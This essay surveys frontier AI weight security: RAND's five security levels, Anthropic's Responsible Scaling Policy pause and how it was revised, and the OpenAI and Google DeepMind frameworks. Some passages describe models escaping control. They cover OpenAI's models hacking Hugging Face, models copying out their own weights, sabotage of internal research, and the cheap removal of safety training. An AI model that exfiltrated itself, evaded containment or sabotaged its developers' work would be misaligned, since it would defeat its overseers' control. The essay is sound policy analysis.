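# Refraining from training AI models beyond what a developer can secure

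## What the principle says and what it takes to protect a model

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the most capable level in existence. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file can run and alter the model without the developer. Some of these companies and some of their critics hold that if a developer could not tolerate an adversary having a model, it should not train that model until it can protect it from theft. The best-known attempt to follow this rule was Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop if security fell behind.

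The principle is that a developer should train a model only if the security in place when its weights first exist is proportionate to the harm someone could do with stolen weights. If that security arrives a year later, thieves have a year to take the weights. How much security is needed depends on what the model can do. Ordinary corporate security is enough for a model that only drafts routine letters, because a thief could do little with it. A model that could guide someone through building a biological weapon needs far stronger protection.

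People who accept the principle still disagree about how much protection a given model needs. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on an effective altruism forum, judged protection against criminal groups appropriate for the models of the time, since criminals might steal weights and publish them. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) goes much further, arguing that America should not let developers advance the frontier at all until they can withstand state hackers. Much of the disagreement comes from the different thieves and models they consider, since Harjas is thinking of a foreign government and a model that could do AI research better than people can.

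A developer that follows the principle must wait to train a model until it can secure that model. Whether waiting only hands the lead to less careful developers is a separate dispute, which depends on facts about those developers that the principle does not cover.

### Theft and escape

"Security" has two easily confused meanings in this debate. Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft by outsiders or the company's own staff. Containment means keeping a model from reaching systems it is not authorised to use.

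The weights of one of Meta's language models leaked onto the internet in March 2023. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites that leak and another at the French developer Mistral. It counts at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Most later work on weight security starts from this study.

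In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain its models, which inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner. A developer whose model weights were perfectly secure against theft could have had the same accident, because it involved what the models did to someone else's computers.

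A model that copied its own weights to an outside machine would defeat both weight security and containment. For this reason, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, argued that developers should treat capable models as a new type of insider threat. She also thought that no system could contain a superhuman AI indefinitely, and that strong containment would only delay its escape. The principle about training concerns weight security, so containment helps to satisfy it only to the extent that it stops a model from copying out its own weights.

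### What a thief gains

Running a stolen model takes few resources. RAND names two requirements, computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (its structure before training). In 2024, the computing power cost an estimated half a US cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost a reported $78 million. The thief avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind the model.

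The thief also escapes nearly every limit the developer places on public use. A company that sells access keeps the weights on its own machines, where it can filter customers' questions and the model's answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so a stolen copy doesn't include them. A copy does keep the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, but that training is cheap to undo. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in a talk in February 2024 that his group had stripped the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model, for a few hundred dollars.

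A thief can retrain a stolen model to add abilities as well as to remove safeguards, and can also scale it up further. Ladish pointed out that the kind of actor willing to steal a model is unlikely to take much care with it afterwards, so even a developer with good plans for keeping its model under control cannot count on the thief to follow them.

For a state with its own AI industry, the main value of a stolen model may be its use in building the next one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that his greatest worry was the theft of a model able to automate AI research. A country that had been far behind could use copies of it to build better models, and the leader would lose its advantage. He thought the theft of GPT-4 would not matter much. His argument supports increasing protection as models become more capable, and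 starting early, because he thought the security would take years to build.

Weights are unusual among the things worth stealing because they are ready to use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, examines the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to guard than weights because an employee can give one away in a brief conversation. They are also less useful to a poorly equipped thief, who would still need the chips, data and engineers to train a model with them.

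Training a new model on the answers of a publicly available one is a different threat from stealing its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies used proxies, resellers and bulk subscriptions, in breach of the developers' terms. Limits on public use are the right defence against this kind of copying, because it depends on a continuing supply of answers that the developer can try to cut off. They don't work against someone who has the weights and can run the model without the developer.

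### An unreleased model and the internet's cryptography

According to Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement (December 2026), researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A thief who stole those models could have used them to find the same weaknesses. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and named no algorithms.

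Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the findings are. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies issued a joint statement saying they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

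Most of the precautions the companies took work only while they hold the sole copies of their models. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and began adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models so that these would not help anyone develop new attacks. Someone who stole the weights would not need the withheld papers, and could strip the safeguards and set the model to the same work. The thief might fail or take a long time, since nobody outside the companies knows how much of the result came from the model and how much from the researchers' methods. But there would be time to try, because Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will surely be slower. The companies also say they have tightened security around their most capable models, which is the only measure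 on their list that directly addresses theft.

### Why the decision falls at training

Most safety policies in the AI industry focus on public release. The developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and then decides whether to release it. In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that this order fits AI badly. Its paper *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists three dangers that testing before release does little or nothing to prevent. Someone may steal the model, employees may secretly misuse it, or the model may pursue goals its developer never intended while it works inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere.

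The risk of theft is harder to end than the other two. Much of the case for the principle rests on this point, which METR makes in a footnote. A company can end the danger from internal use by no longer using a model internally, and it can end misuse by customers by withdrawing the model from the public. But if it stops training, the weights it has already made can still be stolen. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before deployment.

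A developer can in practice hold back at four points, and each of them removes a different danger.

- **Starting a training run.** If the run never starts, the weights never exist and there is nothing to steal. This is the only point at which holding back meets the principle in full.
- **Continuing a run.** Developers save weights at intervals as training proceeds, so a thief has something to take long before the end. Stopping caps how capable the stolen model can be. Training also comes in stages: pretraining, in which the model learns from a great body of data, and later reinforcement learning runs, in which the developer rewards it for good results on tasks. The break between stages is a convenient place to test and, if need be, to stop. The developer must still guard or delete what it has made so far.
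- **Internal deployment.** A company that keeps its own staff and systems from using a finished model avoids misuse by employees and trouble from the model's own conduct at work. Fewer people and machines touch the weights, which makes theft harder, but the weights sit on the company's servers all the same.
- **Public release.** Withholding a model from customers prevents misuse by customers. It takes away some of the ways of attacking the system from outside, and does little else about theft.

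It follows that a company can announce, truthfully, that it is holding a model back, and still be in breach of the principle.

A developer has to decide whether to train a model before it knows what the model will be able to do. Anthropic and OpenAI learned what their models could do to cryptography by testing them, when the weights already existed. METR advises developers to forecast the next model's abilities, to avoid building models that existing protections cannot handle, and at the very least to test models before widespread internal use. It also advises them to secure weights before building anything more powerful. This last step depends least on good forecasting, because security well ahead of what current models require leaves room for error about the next one. A developer that tries to match its security exactly to each model will sometimes discover too late that the security is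 inadequate.

METR acknowledges that secrecy offers some protection, because a thief is less likely to target an unannounced model. That protection is weak against an intelligence agency with a source inside the company.

### RAND's five security levels

Judging whether security matches a danger requires a scale, and nearly everyone in this debate uses RAND's. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources, then defined each security level (SL) as the protection likely to stop the corresponding class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the classes with the staff, time and budget of each.

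| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
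| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services and standard products sensibly. It includes multifactor login, access logs and some encryption of the weights. RAND considers this sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

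At SL2 the company applies industry best practice everywhere. It keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, tracks every copy, and has outside experts review its defences. RAND's benchmark for this level does not cover theft by employees, although RAND counts it among the biggest risks such a company faces.

SL3 adds protection against insiders. The company keeps the weights on a few dedicated systems, and staff can work with them only through a software interface designed to make copying hard. Sensitive actions require more than one person's approval. An elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code looks for ways to break in. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, on the assumption that an attacker already has some access or knowledge the defenders did not expect.

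From SL4 upwards, RAND wants the most critical protections built into hardware rather than left to software alone. These include confidential computing, which shields the weights even while the model is running, and a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. The cap makes use of the difference in size between a frontier model's weights, which run to terabytes, and its written answers, which are tiny. Two terabytes would take about 23 days to leak at one megabyte a second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes a second. RAND's experts argued heatedly over the cap, with some calling it an incredibly useful tool and others calling it both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security. Even a developer that isn't a top target may want this level, because the top states can each mount more than a hundred operations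 a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop.

SL5 requires developers to isolate the stored weights from every outside network, supervise everyone who enters, use extremely reliable suppliers, and increase the number of independent layers of security to eight. RAND equates this level of protection with that given to the most sensitive US government secrets.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the equipment did not exist, and RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but much less about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. When someone says a model "needs SL5", what that would require is therefore still in dispute.

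Work on that goal has since become more concrete. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. They call for a network with no outside connections, containing sealed "weight enclaves" where only approved, signed code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data should hold even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which may rule out training one model across several sites. The chips remain a problem because Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, commercial designs do not account for physical attack, and new security features take years to develop.

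The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It is mainly concerned with a company close to automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. On those dates, SL5 could easily arrive after the model it was meant to protect.

Money and authority are further obstacles. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, concludes that state attackers pose threats no company can meet alone. It ranks a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among the ten most important things still to build. Several of its writers work for a firm that sells security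 services to AI developers, as they disclose, but RAND had said much the same about the need for government help two years earlier.

### Where developers stand

No developer publishes a full audit against RAND's scale, so estimates come from people with partial knowledge. In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, put most companies between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps attempting parts of SL4 and some far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from 2026, describes frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3.

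The newest estimate comes from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below security level 3 (SL3). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), another account of the same report, puts them below SL3. The sources are anonymous and the reviews are not public, but the estimate matches what independent observers had already said. SL3 or slightly below is the best estimate available.

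If it is right, the leading developers have improved their security by less than one level in almost three years. Over the same period, their models have gone from a chatbot whose theft did not worry Aschenbrenner to systems that find flaws in working cryptography. The buyers of such flaws are intelligence agencies, the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. The Financial Times report appeared one day before Anthropic and OpenAI announced what their unreleased models had found.

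## Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop if security fell behind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy required better security for models with more dangerous abilities. If that security would not be ready in time, Anthropic would stop training until it was. Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

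### Where the idea came from

Anthropic credited the approach to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and to ARC Evals, the group that became METR. A week later, the group's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) said that a developer should state in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. It added that the developer must be prepared to pause, and that outsiders need some way to check that it keeps its word.

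One of METR's examples was a model that could guide would-be terrorists through making a biological weapon. A developer would need strong security against theft before it could safely build such a model. If a developer discovered that it already had one without that security, it should protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

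Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, helped METR develop the idea. His later *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general formula: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it has to. In his main example, the model can give a substantial chance (say, over 10 per cent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon to a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer must then ensure that users reliably fail to get such advice from the model and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't ensure this shouldn't even store the model, according to the example.

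Part of the appeal of a conditional promise was political, because people could support it whether or not they expected dangerous models. For those who expected them soon, the promise would soon have an effect, while for those who never expected them, it would require little more than some testing. In *We're Not Ready*, a post from October 2023, Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately, but that he could imagine a much wider consensus for pausing under stated conditions. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her.

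### The safety levels

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired a description of a model's capabilities with the security Anthropic needed to hold the model's weights.

| Level | What the model can do | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic, such as a program that only plays chess | None required |
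| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2 and its rivals in 2023) | Protection against opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal the weights, and states can do so only at significant expense |
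| ASL-4 | Not yet defined. An early guess included a model whose weights would greatly help a malicious AI programme | Not yet defined. An early guess was that theft should be prohibitively costly even for states with help from employees |

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

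The 2023 document calls the security part of each level "Containment Measures", which is confusing because at ASL-3 these measures mainly protected against theft. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to get past even simple security and steal its own weights, but worried about what a malicious or careless thief would do with them.

For the same reason, a model's safety training did not count in its favour. A model belonged at ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1 per cent of the original training could bring out the dangerous ability, and a thief could almost certainly remove the safety training for less than that. To test for self-copying, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert between two and eight hours, such as writing a simple computer worm. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the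 next level.

### The pause

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale up outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. It would delay deployment if safeguards against misuse by users weren't ready, and stop training if security wasn't ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

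Anthropic promised to pause training if a test triggered a warning before the next level's security was in place, and then to work out how dangerous the model was. If the test had triggered too early, the company could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

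This promise is very close to the principle that a developer should have the necessary security in place before the weights exist. It is stricter than METR's example, in which the developer may keep the first dangerous model and must only refrain from training later ones.

### Testing a model that is still in training

Developers can test what a model can do only once its weights exist, so Anthropic planned to test models at intervals during training and to design the tests to give early warning.

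Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as computing power, so a run with twice the computing power and a method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous.

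Suppose a model would become dangerous at 30 units of effective compute, which puts the warning level at 5 units. Anthropic tests the model at 4 units, finds no warning signs and continues training. The model passes the warning level soon afterwards, but the next test is not due until 16 units. That test gives a warning while the model is still safely short of 30 units, and Anthropic pauses training if ASL-3 security isn't ready.

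In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below the warning level and doesn't test again until it has almost four times as much effective compute. Effective compute can then grow only another 1.5-fold before the model reaches the danger level. This margin was supposed to let training continue during testing. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, 1.5-fold growth takes about six weeks, although a large training run already under way might get there faster.

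The scheme can fail if the true margin is smaller than the fourfold gap between tests. If the margin is threefold, for example, the model in the example above becomes dangerous at 15 units. The test at 4 units still finds nothing, and by the test at 16 units Anthropic already holds dangerous weights under security meant for a weaker model.

In an October 2024 review, included in its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed minimal risk for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Some tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic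 thought it unlikely that this had hidden much, but a thief would use such methods, so any ability the tests missed would further reduce the real buffer.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer, kept the fourfold test interval and extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter one had forced Anthropic's teams to hurry. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and to treat the model as having crossed the threshold if it could not. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company. But without a stated margin, outsiders can't check the arithmetic as in the example above.

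The pause changed as well. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not have, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were impossible, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the pretraining of any other model that became as capable as the first, until the security was ready. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harsher steps. It still described the policy as a commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate protection, but these rules mostly concern what to do once such a model exists, and in that respect they are closer to METR's original example.

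The new version also described the thieves more precisely. ASL-3 security had to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, as well as state hackers who attack many targets at once with known techniques. It did not have to stop a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company reasoned that further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not make such a state much more dangerous. This standard is roughly RAND's SL3, and Anthropic had consulted the researchers who wrote the RAND study while drafting the first version. Version 2.2, in May 2025, also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

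Self-copying no longer triggered ASL-3, because Anthropic now thought the level of ability it had first chosen didn't require such strong protection. That level became a checkpoint for further testing. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could automate AI research, and version 2.1, in March 2025, split that threshold in two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the following thresholds and security standards:

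- **Weapons, lower threshold.** A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needs ASL-3 security.
- **Weapons, upper threshold.** A model that substantially improves the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state would probably need ASL-4 security.
- **AI research, lower threshold.** A model that can fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needs ASL-3 security, together with an argument that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.
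- **AI research, upper threshold.** A model that dramatically speeds up AI progress needs at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. "Dramatically" meant packing two average years of progress into one, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

The security required at the lower AI research threshold looks weak. In 2024 Anthropic expected that automating AI research would call for protection against states, especially if progress sped up dramatically. After March 2025 it required only ASL-3 for a model that could do a junior researcher's job, although a state with its own AI industry would gain most from stealing such a model. Anthropic had still not specified what ASL-4 security would involve.

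### The escape clause

METR had foreseen that careful developers might stop while careless ones carried on. It suggested that a developer could keep scaling if other developers posed an unacceptably high risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

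Anthropic's first version was narrower. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. A commercial rival with poor security would hardly have qualified. In a footnote elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic went further and ruled out using other companies' language models as a baseline for its own. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and said that a catastrophic risk from those models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one too.

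A footnote in version 2.0 replaced the emergency exception with one based on competition. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small. This argument from marginal risk is hard to reconcile with the previous year's footnote. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government, but it no longer promised to consult governments first. Anthropic did not include the change in its list of the version's most notable changes.

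As Williams and Freund observe, the wider clause made all of the commitments conditional in principle. It's hard to say how much difference this made at the time. Karnofsky, who supported escape clauses, hoped in 2024 that the situation they were meant for was not imminent, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of models had all shown interest in if-then commitments.

### What people expected of it

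Supporters mainly hoped the promise would get security built early. A company that must stop training when its security is late has a commercial reason to fund security in advance, and its security engineers can point to a deadline. There is some evidence that this worked. According to the Carnegie Endowment piece, Anthropic reported that its security team and several others had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. When Anthropic withdrew the promise in its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, it still counted this pressure among the policy's successes.

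They also wanted other companies to follow. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan hoped competitors would adopt similar policies so that everyone would compete to build more reliable technology, according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*. METR expected developers' experience to give lawmakers tested methods and people who knew how to use them. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund trace laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to them. However, a company can adopt a framework with published thresholds and tests without promising to stop.

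Early critics doubted that the promise was clear enough. One complained that Anthropic had not said clearly when it would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. In the comments on *We're Not Ready*, a defender replied that the commitment was in bold type on the policy's second page, and another reader answered that most of the conditions still came down to consulting experts. The defender has the stronger case on security, because the 2023 rules keep training paused until the next level's protections are in place. But Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and decided whether its own security was adequate, while competing with companies that had made no such promise.

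Others feared that governments would accept company policies in place of law. After readers raised this concern, METR added to its page in October 2023 that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky agreed that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

Some people never believed that Anthropic would stop. A later commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a forum post about the policy, credited the policy with spreading the idea but called its presentation misleading, because it did not strictly require a pause and the commenter did not expect one. Williams and Freund also thought a pause unlikely. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, and Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body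 that advises on the policy. The company had to publish any change before it took effect.

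## Security requirements in the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also publish policies that base a model's security on what the model can do. OpenAI and Meta have each described a level of danger at which they would stop developing a model unless they had adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends security levels for the whole industry but leaves itself free to adopt lower ones. None of the three is as precise as Anthropic was in 2023 about what would stop training and what would allow it to resume.

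### OpenAI

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), its September 2026 assessment of the model GPT-6 Astra, still uses the second version's thresholds. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework to deal with new legal requirements, but calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

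Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability. For each, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the upper threshold, Critical, if it creates a new kind of danger. These are dangers of killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or of causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A model is High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.
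- **Cyberattacks.** A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.
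- **AI self-improvement.** A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have helped in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the first time it had rated any model Critical. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety policies, had thought that OpenAI's Critical thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research sounded very high.

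For AI research, OpenAI gives two signs that a model has become Critical. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is that the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Waiting for the second sign would be risky, because three months at five times the 2024 speed would produce about fifteen months of progress at the old pace, and a thief could take the model at any point in those three months.

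OpenAI requires security controls for a High model during development, while safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until release. This is the right order because a model can be stolen before it is released. The controls include several layers of defence, strict limits on which employees have access, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and external audits. OpenAI aligns them with general standards for corporate and government computing.

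OpenAI's policy does not name the attackers these controls should stop, so the controls are hard to place on RAND's scale. AI Lab Watch guessed SL2 or slightly better, and complained that outsiders could hardly tell whether OpenAI was meeting the standard. OpenAI also does not promise to stop training a High model if the controls are late.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not written such a standard for any of the three abilities. The policy also requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so OpenAI must put the protections in place, not just specify them, before resuming. Neither rule covers what should happen in the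 meantime to the weights OpenAI already has. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to lock down access to such weights and consider deleting them.

OpenAI also requires extra protection for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, which is the part of its policy closest to the principle that security should be in place before the weights exist. This protection depends heavily on the forecast, because OpenAI regularly tests models only before release and tests them partway through development only if it already suspects a severe risk at that stage. It has no fixed testing interval like Anthropic's fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model could become Critical between tests without anyone at the company noticing.

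The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to halt. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can act without it. A committee of the board can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

#### If a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

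These conditions are stricter than those Anthropic set for itself in 2024, when it gave no minimum for its own protections. But they are hard to apply to weight security. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't simply demonstrate how secure it is, even if it wants to. OpenAI would struggle to find out how well a rival guards its weights, or to prove that it guards its own better. The minimum also depends on the rival's security. If the rival had published its weights, almost any protection would count as better. Theft of OpenAI's model would then add little danger if the two models were equally capable, but a great deal if OpenAI's was much more capable.

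#### The planned revision

In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face and early tests of Astra had alarmed it, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework. It wants to combine its safeguards for training and for release, including monitoring, alignment (making a model behave as intended) and limits on what models can access. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it now thinks developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It is writing a framework to make this a rule.

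Such a rule would move an important decision from release to training, in line with the principle. But OpenAI's plans mostly concern containment, and a thief could still steal the weights of a model that behaves well and is well contained.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind adopted its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and added recommended security levels in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) dates from 17 April 2026. The company defines Critical Capability Levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody took precautions. For each one, it recommends a security level based on RAND's scale.

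| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it as a crime syndicate could |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want it, but defenders can adapt, so higher security isn't worth the cost to innovation |
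| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | SL2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself in other ways |
| Speed up AI progress substantially compared with past rates | SL3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models, but the speed-up also depends on the systems around the model |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power might soon have far more dangerous models |

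SL2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks, a team dedicated to insider threats and exercises that simulate a sophisticated attack. At every level, Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals without committing to RAND's detailed list of measures. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new level as an improvement but finds that the policy still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

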